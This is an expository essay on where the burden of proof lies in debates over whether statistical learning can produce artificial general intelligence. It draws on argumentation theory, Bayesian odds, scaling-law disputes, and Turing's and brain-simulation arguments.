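# The burden of proof in debates about whether statistical learning can produce artificial general intelligence

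## What the two sides claim and what a burden of proof is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do any intellectual work a person can do. Most of today's leading AI systems are built with statistical learning, in which a computer fits a model to data instead of following rules written by a programmer. People disagree about whether these methods can lead to AGI, and they often begin by arguing about who bears the burden of proof, which is the obligation to support a claim adequately or have it set aside. Some hold that anyone who expects AGI from statistical learning has to prove it. Others hold that anyone who claims there is a barrier has to prove that. A third group would drop fixed burdens and argue about probabilities and consequences instead.

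### Statistical learning and AGI

Suppose someone wants to predict how long her kettle takes to boil. She times it with half a litre of water (110 seconds), one litre (190) and a litre and a half (300). She then picks a kind of model, such as a straight line, in which the time equals one number plus another number multiplied by the litres of water. These two adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. Fitting the model means looking for parameter values that make its errors small, and the standard method, least squares, minimises the sum of the squared errors. Here it gives 10 and 190, so the line predicts a time in seconds of 10 + 190 × litres. Each of the three predictions is off by five or ten seconds.

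A curve with three parameters would pass through all three points exactly, so it fits the original data better than the line does. But the line predicts new cases better, because the curve also fitted the chance variation in the three timings. With 1.2 litres, the kettle takes 240 seconds; the line predicts 238 and the curve about 230. With two litres, it takes 395 seconds; the line predicts 390 and the curve 440.

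At any scale, statistical learning means fitting a model's parameters to data or feedback so that the model performs well on new cases. Two features of the kettle example recur in arguments about AGI. The data alone favoured the curve, so the preference for a straight line came from the person who chose the method. Researchers call such a built-in preference an inductive bias. The two-litre test also lay outside the range of the original timings, a small example of what they call distribution shift.

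A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has billions of parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the piece that did come next, and engineers check the result on text that they held back. Reinforcement learning uses feedback instead of a fixed set of examples. The system tries actions, a reward signal scores the results (a game won, a program that passes its tests), and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring actions more probable. Developers now commonly use both methods on the same model. Both count as statistical learning because the parameters come from data or feedback and the aim is good performance on new cases.

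For the purposes of this dispute, AGI is a system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do, including some metacognition, such as knowing when to ask a person for clarification. This is close to the definition of a fully general system, the top level of a scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI systems. A system that covers only the majority of task domains is one level lower. Physical skill would make a system more general, but most of the dispute is about cognition and leaves it out. Other definitions set different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, uses the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". The choice of definition can change who has to prove what.

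### Four claims and their denials

Arguments about AGI and statistical learning tend to slide between four claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Denial |
|---|---|
| **Possible in principle:** some system that statistical learning could produce would be AGI. | No system that statistical learning could produce would be AGI, whatever the resources. |
| **Feasible:** people could find such a system with data, computing power and time that they can really get. | Nobody could find one with obtainable resources, whether or not one exists in principle. |
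| **Likely by a date:** the chance that someone builds one by, say, 2040 is above one half. | The chance is one half or less. |
| **Inevitable:** someone will build one sooner or later, whatever people decide. | Events could go otherwise. People might fail, or stop, or get there by another method. |

Anyone who accepts that AGI is inevitable must accept that it is feasible, and anyone who accepts that it is feasible must accept that it is possible in principle. Denying a weaker claim therefore means denying the stronger ones. A proof that statistical learning cannot produce AGI even in principle would refute every claim in the table, while a good argument against a predicted date would refute only that prediction. A forecaster who gives AGI a one in ten chance of arriving by 2040 can still think it feasible. Someone can also think AGI is feasible and even likely but not inevitable, because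 governments could forbid it.

Possibility in principle is the claim on which the rest depend, and its logical form matters for what follows. Let *s* stand for any system that statistical learning could produce and *t* for any cognitive task that people can do. The claim is then

∃*s* ∀*t*: *s* can do *t*

or in words, there is a system that can do every task. Its denial is

∀*s* ∃*t*: *s* cannot do *t*

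which means that every system fails at some task or other. One example would establish the claim. The denial is a negative existence claim, an assertion that nothing of a given kind exists or ever will, and a list of systems that have failed so far does not cover the systems that nobody has built yet.

The order of "there is" and "every" is easy to get wrong. A denier only has to show that each system fails at some task, which may differ from system to system. Finding a single task that defeats all systems (∃*t* ∀*s*: *s* cannot do *t*) would be enough, but it is a stronger claim than the denial needs. An optimist, in turn, has to show more than that for every task there is some system that can do it (∀*t* ∃*s*: *s* can do *t*), because those systems may be a chess program, a translation program and many others, none of which is AGI.

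### Burdens in court and in argument

Much of the vocabulary for discussing who must prove what comes from courts. Common-law courts divide the burden of proof in two. A party with the burden of production must bring enough evidence on an issue for the court to consider it. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince whoever decides the facts, to a legal standard that is "more likely than not" in most civil suits and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal trials. The burden of persuasion stays with one party, while the burden of production can pass back and forth. Similarly, a critic who points to a task that current language models fail has produced enough evidence that the other side ought to answer, but may still be far from persuading anyone that no later system could do it.

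The American jurist John Henry Wigmore called the burden of proof a "risk of nonpersuasion" and thought it worked the same way in the market or the home as in court. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) describes his example, in which A wants M to do something and M will do nothing if still in doubt. A therefore bears the risk of failing to persuade M. On this view, the burden depends on who is asking whom for what. A laboratory bears it when asking investors to pay for AGI, and a critic bears it when asking a funding agency to drop the same research as hopeless.

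Even in law, logic alone does not determine who bears the burden of proof. The philosopher Douglas Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, mentions contributory negligence, the doctrine that an injured person cannot recover damages if his own carelessness helped cause the injury. In some American states the injured person had to prove that he had been careful, while in England and other states the defendant had to prove that the injured person had been careless.

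Writers on burdens in ordinary argument usually start from the idea of presumption in Whately's nineteenth-century textbook *Elements of Rhetoric*. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) quotes his definition of a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", which means that an opinion stands until somebody brings a sufficient reason against it. It does not mean that the opinion is probably true.

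The presumption can shift from one side to the other. When Christianity was new, Whately argued, its preachers had to give reasons for believing it; once it was established, those who denied its divine origin had to explain how it could have arisen without one. The presumption can also differ from person to person. An Anglican and a Presbyterian, for example, may each presume in favor of the church he already belongs to. One presumption can also rebut another. A reformer who wants to lift a restriction faces the presumption against change, but can answer that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show the need for it.

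Both sides in the AGI dispute can make all these moves, which is a reason to distrust quick appeals to presumption. An engineer who trains neural networks and a linguist who thinks they miss something essential about language may be in the position of the Anglican and the Presbyterian. Alfred Sidgwick, a Victorian logician whose objection Godden and Walton report, went further. He argued that a court has the authority to set rules about presumption but everyday argument has no such authority, so to lay the burden on someone is only to "request it as a favour". Someone who refuses risks, at worst, leaving the audience unconvinced. Sidgwick seems right that nobody can enforce a burden in an open scientific dispute, but failing to convince an audience still matters to anyone who wants that audience to act.

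In his own account, Walton treats argument as a dialogue between two sides that needs no judge. A burden of proof is the strength of argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. Part of it is set at the outset, when each participant declares a thesis, and lasts for the whole discussion. Further burdens arise from individual moves and shift as the discussion goes on. Suppose Anna maintains that language models will become AGI and Ben maintains that they cannot. Anna cites rising scores on a test, and Ben answers that the models had seen the questions in training. Ben now owes some support for that assertion. If he gives it, Anna has to reply or give up the scores as evidence. Throughout the exchange, each of them still owes a case for their own thesis.

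A debater who loses track of which side has the burden of proof can lose a strong position. Walton repeats Whately's comparison to troops who could easily hold a fort but march out into the open field and are defeated. A critic makes the same mistake by offering a shaky proof that statistical learning cannot produce artificial general intelligence, when they could have said that the other side has not shown that it can.

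### Whoever asserts must prove

The person who makes a claim usually has to prove it, a practice lawyers summarize as "he who asserts must prove." People who doubt that statistical learning can lead to AGI sometimes cite this maxim. They are right to apply it to opponents who claim that it will, but those who claim that it cannot must also prove their claim.

Walton's terms make the difference clear. In what he calls a dispute, one side's thesis is the negation of the other's, and both carry a burden. In a "weakly opposed" difference of opinion one side defends a thesis and the other merely doubts it, and then the defender carries the burden alone. So the maxim helps the person who only doubts. It gives nothing to the person who says that AGI by this route is impossible. (Strictly, "it will" and "it cannot" are not even negations of each other. If AGI by this route were possible and nobody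 ever built it, both would be false, so refuting one does not prove the other.)

The sociologist Marcello Truzzi drew a similar line in 1987, in a passage that *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* quotes. He wrote that a true sceptic says a claim is "not proved rather than disproved" and, since he asserts nothing, has nothing to prove. Truzzi contrasted him with the critic who puts forward a negative hypothesis, such as "Language models will never become AGI". Truzzi's sceptic would say only that nobody has shown they can. In a heated exchange, the same person may well say both.

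In *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) argue that putting the burden on whoever makes the *positive* claim does not save the maxim, partly because a positive claim is so easy to reword as a negative one. For example, "some system can do every task" is logically equivalent to "it is false that every system fails at some task". They also give a case where the burden plainly lies on a denial. Historians no longer have to provide evidence that the Nazis used Zyklon B in the camps, even though that is the positive claim, and anyone who denies it has to make the case.

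### Evidential and prudential burdens

What places the burden, on Pigliucci and Boudry's account, is background knowledge. They call a burden evidential when it depends on how probable a claim is before anyone counts the new evidence. The less probable the claim, the more its defender has to bring. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows how much more. In odds form it reads

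P(H | E) / P(¬H | E) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)]

where H is the hypothesis, ¬H its denial and E the new evidence. The left side gives the odds on H after the evidence. The first factor on the right gives the odds before it, and the second, the likelihood ratio, tells how much more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

Suppose dealers offer a museum ancient coins, of which one in fifty is genuine, so the odds that a given coin is genuine are 1 to 49. A test of the metal passes 98 per cent of genuine coins and 7 per cent of forgeries, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 98/7, or 14. After a pass, the odds are 14 to 49, a probability of about 22 per cent, so the coin is still probably a forgery even though the test is good. If the coin also passes a second, independent test of the same quality, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. One pass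 does not discharge the dealer's evidential burden, which is to provide evidence strong enough to overcome odds of 49 to 1 against.

That is different from winning an argument. Walton describes a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, which polled its audience before and after each debate and gave the victory to the speaker who had shifted the count. Under that rule, the first metal test would count as a clear win, because it raised the probability that the coin is genuine from 2 per cent to 22. But a museum deciding whether to buy the coin cares about the final probability, not how far it has risen.

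The starting odds strongly affect who bears the burden, so it matters where they come from. Pigliucci and Boudry point out that if everyone may choose their own, the burden becomes a matter of personal opinion, and a believer in flying saucers can declare alien visits probable from the start. They want the starting probabilities to come from agreement among the relevant experts, and suggest that where the experts are silent, the burden arguably rests on whoever makes the new or interesting claim. They also warn against starting with a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In odds form, zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could change the mind of someone who starts by treating AGI as strictly impossible.

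A prudential burden depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If buying a forgery would hurt the museum ten times as much as turning away a genuine coin, the museum should buy only when the odds that a coin is genuine are better than 10 to 1. Two passes give odds of only 4 to 1, but a third would raise them to 56 to 1. Pigliucci and Boudry use the smoke alarm as an example where a miss is worse than a false alarm. The presumption of innocence is their example of the reverse, since courts regard convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. In their view, weighing harms never replaces estimating probabilities. A precautionary rule that ignored how plausible a danger was would paralyse policy, because someone can suspect almost anything of being harmful. But where the probabilities are equal, a difference in harm can decide who has to make the case. Two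 people could agree about every probability concerning AGI and still place the burden differently, if one was more worried about being unprepared for it and the other about spending a fortune on an approach that fails.

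## The view that those who expect AGI must prove their case

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra and said "Welcome to the AGI era". Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips OpenAI used to train the model, wrote that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

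Few people would call that complaint unfair. Someone who says that AGI exists claims to have an example that would settle the matter, so they should be able to define AGI and show that the example fits the definition. It is harder to say what someone who only expects AGI must prove, because there is no machine to examine yet, but critics think they must prove a good deal.

### Why the claim might be extraordinary

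In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that someone testing a child's intelligence assumes that the child has human intelligence and asks how much, whereas with a machine the question is whether it has any. Roitblat sees no *a priori* reason to think that computers have human-like intelligence, so it would take strong evidence to conclude that they do.

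He then argues that what we know about the models makes the claim less plausible still. Developers train language models to fill in missing words. The simplest explanation of their fluent answers is that they reproduce patterns from the training text. Anyone who says that the same training also produced the thought processes of a general intelligence is adding something that the known facts do not require. Roitblat calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he thinks the evidence is absent. (High test scores are not enough for him, because a right answer does not reveal how the system reached it.)

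Roitblat argues that much of what looks like the machine's intelligence comes from the people who built it. They choose the training data, the layers of the network, the way words become numbers, the training task, the measure of success and often the prompt. In his account, the machine only adjusts the parameters. He compares it to a runner who drives to within a few feet of the end of a marathon and then walks across the line. He cites a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues compared a language model's diagnoses with those of physicians, some of whom could use the model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's prompt, while the physicians wrote theirs in minutes. Roitblat concludes that the trial compared prompts rather than intelligence. He calls the human contribution "anthropogenic debt" and says a general intelligence would have to do without it.

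One item in that debt is insight, which Roitblat illustrates with a puzzle. A checkerboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes cover it, two squares to each. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? They can't, because each domino covers one red and one black square, and opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour are left and only 30 of the other. A computer could instead try one arrangement after another, but it would have to start again for a larger board, where the same reasoning still works. Roitblat grants that current models can repeat this solution, since people have published it, but he thinks they could not find such a shift of viewpoint for a problem that nobody has solved.

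That last claim looks weaker than it did in 2025. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that AGI has not arrived, yet they accept that language models have in some cases produced correct solutions to open problems in mathematics. This does not prove that the models had the kind of insight Roitblat describes, but copying a published answer cannot be the whole explanation. There is also some evidence that models can supply some of their own representations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, given a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and made up its own shorthand. It still relied on people to design the games and the scoring, though it relied on them less than the claim suggests.

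A deeper problem with the argument is that "extraordinary" refers to the starting odds, which the two sides disagree about. Suppose a sceptic gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that some statistical learning system will be AGI, and an engineer gives 1 in 5. Both then see a result that they agree is twenty times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2 per cent, while the engineer's rise from 1:4 to 5:1, or about 83 per cent. Both have updated correctly. Telling the engineer that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence only restates that the sceptic started with lower odds.

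Roitblat bases his low starting probability on how the models learn, which is better than a bare appeal to common sense. But the engineer can use the same fact to argue for a higher one. Following the argument makes it easier to predict the last line of a proof reliably, and working out who did it makes it easier to predict the end of a detective story, so training on prediction might reward a model for developing those abilities. Someone who thinks the brain is a kind of computer will also not find it extraordinary that another computer could match it. Pigliucci and Boudry wanted the relevant experts to agree on the starting probability, but the experts disagree in this case.

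Roitblat also goes further than doubting, claiming that current and foreseeable generative models *cannot* reach AGI, so he has a burden of proof too. He says AGI may still be achievable with inventions that nobody has made yet.

### What "inevitable" commits a speaker to

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a more exact demand of people who call AGI inevitable. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some program with human-like behaviour is possible in principle. But they argue that this does not make AGI inevitable, citing the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

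Their argument treats building AGI as a search through the space of possible programs. If the search is bound to succeed in practice, there must be a method that finds a suitable program, if there is one, in a realistic amount of time. Computer scientists call a method tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*. A method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 of them when *n* is 100. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which at a billion steps a second would last some 40 trillion years. So whoever says that AGI is inevitable, van Rooij and colleagues conclude, has to prove that a tractable method can exist and also that they have it. (They claim a theorem that no such method can exist, but the demand makes sense without it.)

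The demand may be too strict. Engineers might find one program that works without having a procedure guaranteed to solve every problem of that kind, just as a locksmith can open one lock without a method that opens every lock. People also call things inevitable without mathematical proof. Still, a trend does not establish that a search must succeed, and nobody has offered anything stronger, so I think the argument works as a challenge to the word "inevitable".

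This objection to calling AGI inevitable does not apply to calling it likely. A geologist with good rock samples can reasonably put the chance of striking oil at 70 per cent without having a method that is certain to find it. She must give reasons for the 70 per cent, but that is a different and smaller task. Someone who expects AGI by 2040 is in the same position, and can stop calling it inevitable without giving up the forecast. But if AGI is only likely, the choices of governments and companies may matter, and nobody can dismiss those choices by saying that AGI will come anyway.

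### Scaling as a hypothesis

Marcus's main target is the scaling hypothesis, which says that more data and computing power will be enough to produce AGI. His doubts predate today's chatbots. In 1997 he trained small neural networks to output the same number they were given, a rule a person would see at once. The numbers were in binary, and he trained the networks only on even ones. They copied those and some other even numbers, but failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111 in binary), for example, a network output 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place.

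In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus used this experiment to explain the faults of much larger networks. He listed ten concerns, among them that deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) needed enormous amounts of data, transferred poorly to new situations, had no natural way of handling the nested structure of sentences and did not distinguish causes from correlations. He thought many of these came from the same failure to go beyond the training examples. One of his cases was a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who tested sixteen models that answered questions about short passages. When they added a distracting sentence to each passage, the models' average accuracy fell from 75 per cent to 36.

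In *Deep Learning*, Marcus doubted that deep learning alone could feasibly lead to AGI, but he did not say that AGI was impossible. With infinite data and computing power, he wrote, there might be little need for any other technique, but we never have infinite data. In the closing pages he recommended keeping deep learning as "one tool among many" and joining it to symbolic systems, which work with explicit rules and variables, as in the equation *f* = *ma*. He held much the same view in December 2025, when Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported his opinion that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, although AGI could.

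By then the main evidence on the other side was the so-called scaling laws. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way as the model, its training data and the computing power grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. For computing power *C*, the relation has the form

error = *a* × *C*^(−α)

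where *a* and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α is 0.05, for instance, every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about 11 per cent.

*The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) repeats two objections that Marcus first published in 2022. The first is that scaling laws are observations, not laws like gravity. They might stop holding, just as Moore's law, the decades-long trend in computer chips, arguably began to slow. The second is that the error measures how well a model predicts words, and better prediction is not the same as the understanding that AGI would need. The second objection seems more important to me because it would stand even if the curve continued forever. Anyone who argues from scaling has to support two steps, from past errors to future errors and from small errors to general intelligence, and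 the equation covers only the first.

The industry has partly conceded the first objection. Marcus quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who said in late 2024 that the scaling laws "are not physical laws". By then companies had begun to describe two newer kinds of scaling, which give models longer training after the initial phase and more time to work on each problem. Marcus replied that these were also empirical generalisations. In September 2025 he called scaling a "speculative and unproven hypothesis" in the *New York Times* (quoted in Mind Matters, 2025).

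He also argued that the bet was already failing. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used fifteen times the computing power of its predecessor, yet it still described to Marcus an earthquake in Montana that had never happened and could not label the parts of a bicycle. *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* proposes the remedy from 2018 with some additions: systems that combine networks with symbols, models of how the world works, and an account of causes.

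Examples like the bicycle have a poor record as evidence about later models. In *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, Scott Alexander checked Marcus's earlier lists of OpenAI models' mistakes and found that later versions had quickly fixed most of them. Marcus replied that the models had become more likely to answer correctly, but that the underlying problem, their lack of "cognitive models of the world", remained. He may have been right, but his reply would fit almost any improvement, so Marcus needs to specify a result that would count against it.

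Calling a claim a hypothesis is also not an objection to it, since every forecast is a hypothesis. Moore's law was never a law of physics, but a manufacturer who refused to plan around it until it was proven would have lost a great deal of money. Because scaling is a hypothesis, its supporters need evidence, but that doesn't settle how much evidence they already have.

After Astra's release, Marcus wrote that it looked like a genuine advance, and that he felt vindicated because it built symbolic models of the world while solving some of its hardest problems. (gleem quotes the post in *On Progress Toward AGI*, on a physics forum.) He may have been right that such models were needed. But if Astra learned to build them through training, then statistical learning supplied what he had expected to come from elsewhere, and the same evidence that supports his case for symbols weakens his case that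 statistical learning is limited. Still, the result would vindicate "scale is all you need" only if greater scale produced the change, and we can't establish that from one model's success.

Forrester, on the other hand, objects that Marcus helped develop a definition of AGI but switched, after Huang's announcement, to ten requirements taken from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Anyone who asks for proof should say beforehand what would satisfy them, because otherwise no evidence, however good, can meet the burden.

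### Whether more data can replace efficient learning

Another argument against scaling is that general intelligence means learning quickly from little experience, so a system that has slowly acquired many skills does not have it. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of AlphaStar, a system that Google's DeepMind laboratory built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large set of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the game's top league. The essay compares this with a hypothetical professional who has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, far more than any real player. That comes to about 23 years of continuous play, so the human would still have learned more than 2,500 times faster.

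The essay raises three objections to the obvious reply, which is to give the machine 2,500 times as much data. The first is physical. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates that a second expansion of reinforcement learning for language models, as large as the one developers have already made, would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Second, the data for many skills do not exist, since hardly anyone records psychotherapy sessions or closed-door negotiations. Third, even where data are plentiful, the situation changes. Some top players suspect that AlphaStar's results levelled off because its opponents met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it, while its own parameters stayed fixed.

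I find this the most useful form of the demand for proof because it identifies what is missing. Anyone who expects scaling alone to produce AGI should be able to say where the data for a therapist or a negotiator will come from, or why the system will need less of it. The demand does not cover statistical learning in general, since new ideas within deep learning could one day change the situation, as the essay acknowledges.

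Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. According to the essay, nobody could point to a single correct and novel idea from a language model in any scientific or academic field, but the solutions to open problems in mathematics are now examples. Learning during training is also not the only kind that matters. A model with fixed parameters can still learn the rules of a new game from what has happened so far, if it can retain that information. On the puzzles described earlier, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels. Memory made a large difference to its score, which was 62.7 per cent when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep and 99.9 per cent with a set-up that also preserved its earlier reasoning.

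That is efficient learning by any ordinary standard, at least within one game. Slow and expensive training can evidently produce a system that learns quickly, which is roughly what the essay said scaling could not do. But a game gives clear feedback within minutes. It is still fair to ask for evidence from people who say such a system could learn an unfamiliar job over several months, with late and ambiguous feedback.

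### How much the failed forecasts count

The optimists also have a long record of being wrong. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected that "in a visible future" the problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Roitblat quotes the passage, as do van Rooij and colleagues, who treat it as the forerunner of today's claims.

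There are many later examples. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, now or in the near future. Marcus replied in 2018 that machines still could not reliably understand sentences. In 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, announced that "The Game is Over!" and that only scaling remained. In 2024 Musk predicted an AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Even Brockman, who believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, was referring to a model released eight months after that date.

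These failures differ. Simon gave no deadline, and the program he was discussing, the General Problem Solver, followed rules written by people, so his mistake is weak evidence about statistical learning in particular. Musk's missed date refuted only the claim that included it. Things that are eventually invented also have failed forecasts behind them, since every prediction that they would arrive sooner was wrong.

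The record mainly reduces the value of optimism as evidence. Suppose that prominent researchers announce AGI within twenty years 90 per cent of the time when it is that close, and 80 per cent of the time when it is not. Their announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 9/8, so someone who gave AGI within twenty years a probability of 10 per cent should raise it to about 11 per cent. A listener can therefore almost ignore the announcement, but should not count it against AGI, because it still makes AGI slightly more probable.

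The long wait is slightly stronger evidence. Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. It assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success and that all values of that chance are equally probable at the start. After *n* years without success, the chance of success within the next *m* years is then *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Simon's talk was 68 years before the end of 2025, so under this rule the chance of AGI in the seven years to the end of 2032 would be 7/76, or about 9 per cent.

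This estimate is crude, since computing power has grown enormously since 1957, which is a reason to raise it, and there may be essential discoveries that nobody is close to making, which is a reason to lower it. Still, the history alone justifies enough caution to make "almost certainly by 2032" look rash without further evidence. It does not justify a figure as low as the one in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, which puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. Moving from 9 per cent to so low a number would take evidence about a hundred times more probable if AGI is not coming by then than if it is, and anyone who gives that number has to supply it.

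## The view that those who claim a barrier must prove it

Optimists, in turn, ask critics to justify saying that statistical learning can never produce AGI, since that claim covers every system that anyone will ever train. Many optimists go further and presume by default that no barrier exists, so they treat AGI as possible until a critic shows otherwise.

### "You will never make a machine do X"

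The demand predates the field. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, reviewed objections to the idea of a thinking machine. Many had the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". The examples of X he collected include being kind, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new (Turing, 1950).

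Turing remarked that people usually offered no support for these statements, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had met. Someone sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each useful for one narrow job and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing thought the sample was poor because most of those machines could store very little information, which he blamed for many of their limitations. He compared this reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

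That is a good answer to a bare "never", but it does not show that a machine can do X. It also fails against a critic who has a reason to think that more storage or more data would not help. Turing replied to critics of this kind. Results in mathematical logic, including one of his own, imply that any given computer will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or not at all, and these critics concluded that the human mind was superior. His short answer was that they had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that people have no such limits.

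When he came to his own case, he admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". If he'd had any, he wrote, he would not have taken such pains over the fallacies of his opponents. He described two of his own analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief". Really satisfactory support, he thought, could only come from waiting until the end of the century and then trying the experiment, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. (Jack Copeland's introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, as the paper is called, quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who said that Turing meant it less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as propaganda.)

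Turing would have been surprised if playing the imitation game well needed more than a billion binary digits of storage, which is about 125 megabytes. Ordinary computers had far more than that by 2000, but none could do it. So either he had underestimated the storage or nobody had found the program. Instead of writing the program by hand, he hoped to build a simple "child machine" and teach it, partly with rewards and punishments, which is close to what people in this dispute now call statistical learning.

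### The argument from the brain

Many people think the human brain supplies the positive argument that Turing lacked. They argue that brains are physical systems with general intelligence, so a physical system can be generally intelligent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said something similar on a panel in Heidelberg in 2022. *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes him as saying that people "also use some kind of neural nets in their brains", and reports that he therefore believed deep learning could reach human-like reasoning. He did not think enlarging existing networks would be enough.

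This argument puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who thinks intelligence needs something non-physical, but few critics in this dispute think so. The brain shows that evolution could produce general intelligence over hundreds of millions of years. It does not show that engineers can produce it, still less that they can do so by fitting parameters to data.

In 2022 Scott Alexander tried to make those steps look smaller. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, GPT-3 had about 100 billion, and the brain has 100 trillion, on a comparison that he himself called irresponsible. By that comparison, a system 100,000 times smaller than a brain could reason a little, and one 1,000 times smaller could reason noticeably better. He also pointed out that about five million years separate chimpanzees from humans, enough time for evolution to enlarge the brain but probably not to produce a fundamentally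 new design. Perhaps simple pattern matching turns into an understanding of the world as a network grows. Alexander said he was "close to 50-50" on whether this was true. That is enough to support his complaint that Marcus seemed to have ruled it out, but not to justify a presumption that there is no barrier.

A stronger form of the argument replaces the analogy with a principle of physics. The Church-Turing thesis of the 1930s holds that a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer, can compute anything a person could compute by following mechanical rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea from procedures to physical systems. His version, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, holds that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Classical computers cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense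 Deutsch intended, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can.

The philosophers Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the argument but set it out clearly. The brain is a finite physical system. The laws of physics govern how its state changes, and for a closed quantum system the rule is

state at time *t* = e^(−i*Ht*/ħ) × state at time 0

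where *H*, the Hamiltonian, represents the energies and interactions of everything in the system and ħ is a constant of nature. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as precisely as anyone likes. So there is no barrier in principle to a computer that does what a brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is an unproved conjecture, and that physics offers good models mainly of artificial or highly idealised situations. Their more important reply is that, even if the principle were true, running the simulation would require *H* and the initial state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and for the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has those equations or could measure that initial state.

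This seems decisive against copying a particular person's brain particle by particle, but AGI does not require such a copy. Turing had already answered a similar objection, that a digital machine could not follow the nervous system exactly because a tiny error in the measured size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what the system does next. He compared the nervous system with a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers, but it could give the right sort of answer. Asked for the value of π, it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, an AGI has to be able to do the things people can do, but it does not have to do what a particular person would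 have done next.

Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation would only reproduce one possible course of events in one brain, and would not be a model that predicts an open environment. But a living brain also follows only one course of events, and they accept that it can respond adequately to situations it was not prepared for. If a simulated brain responded equally well, it would be generally intelligent, even if it could not predict an open environment.

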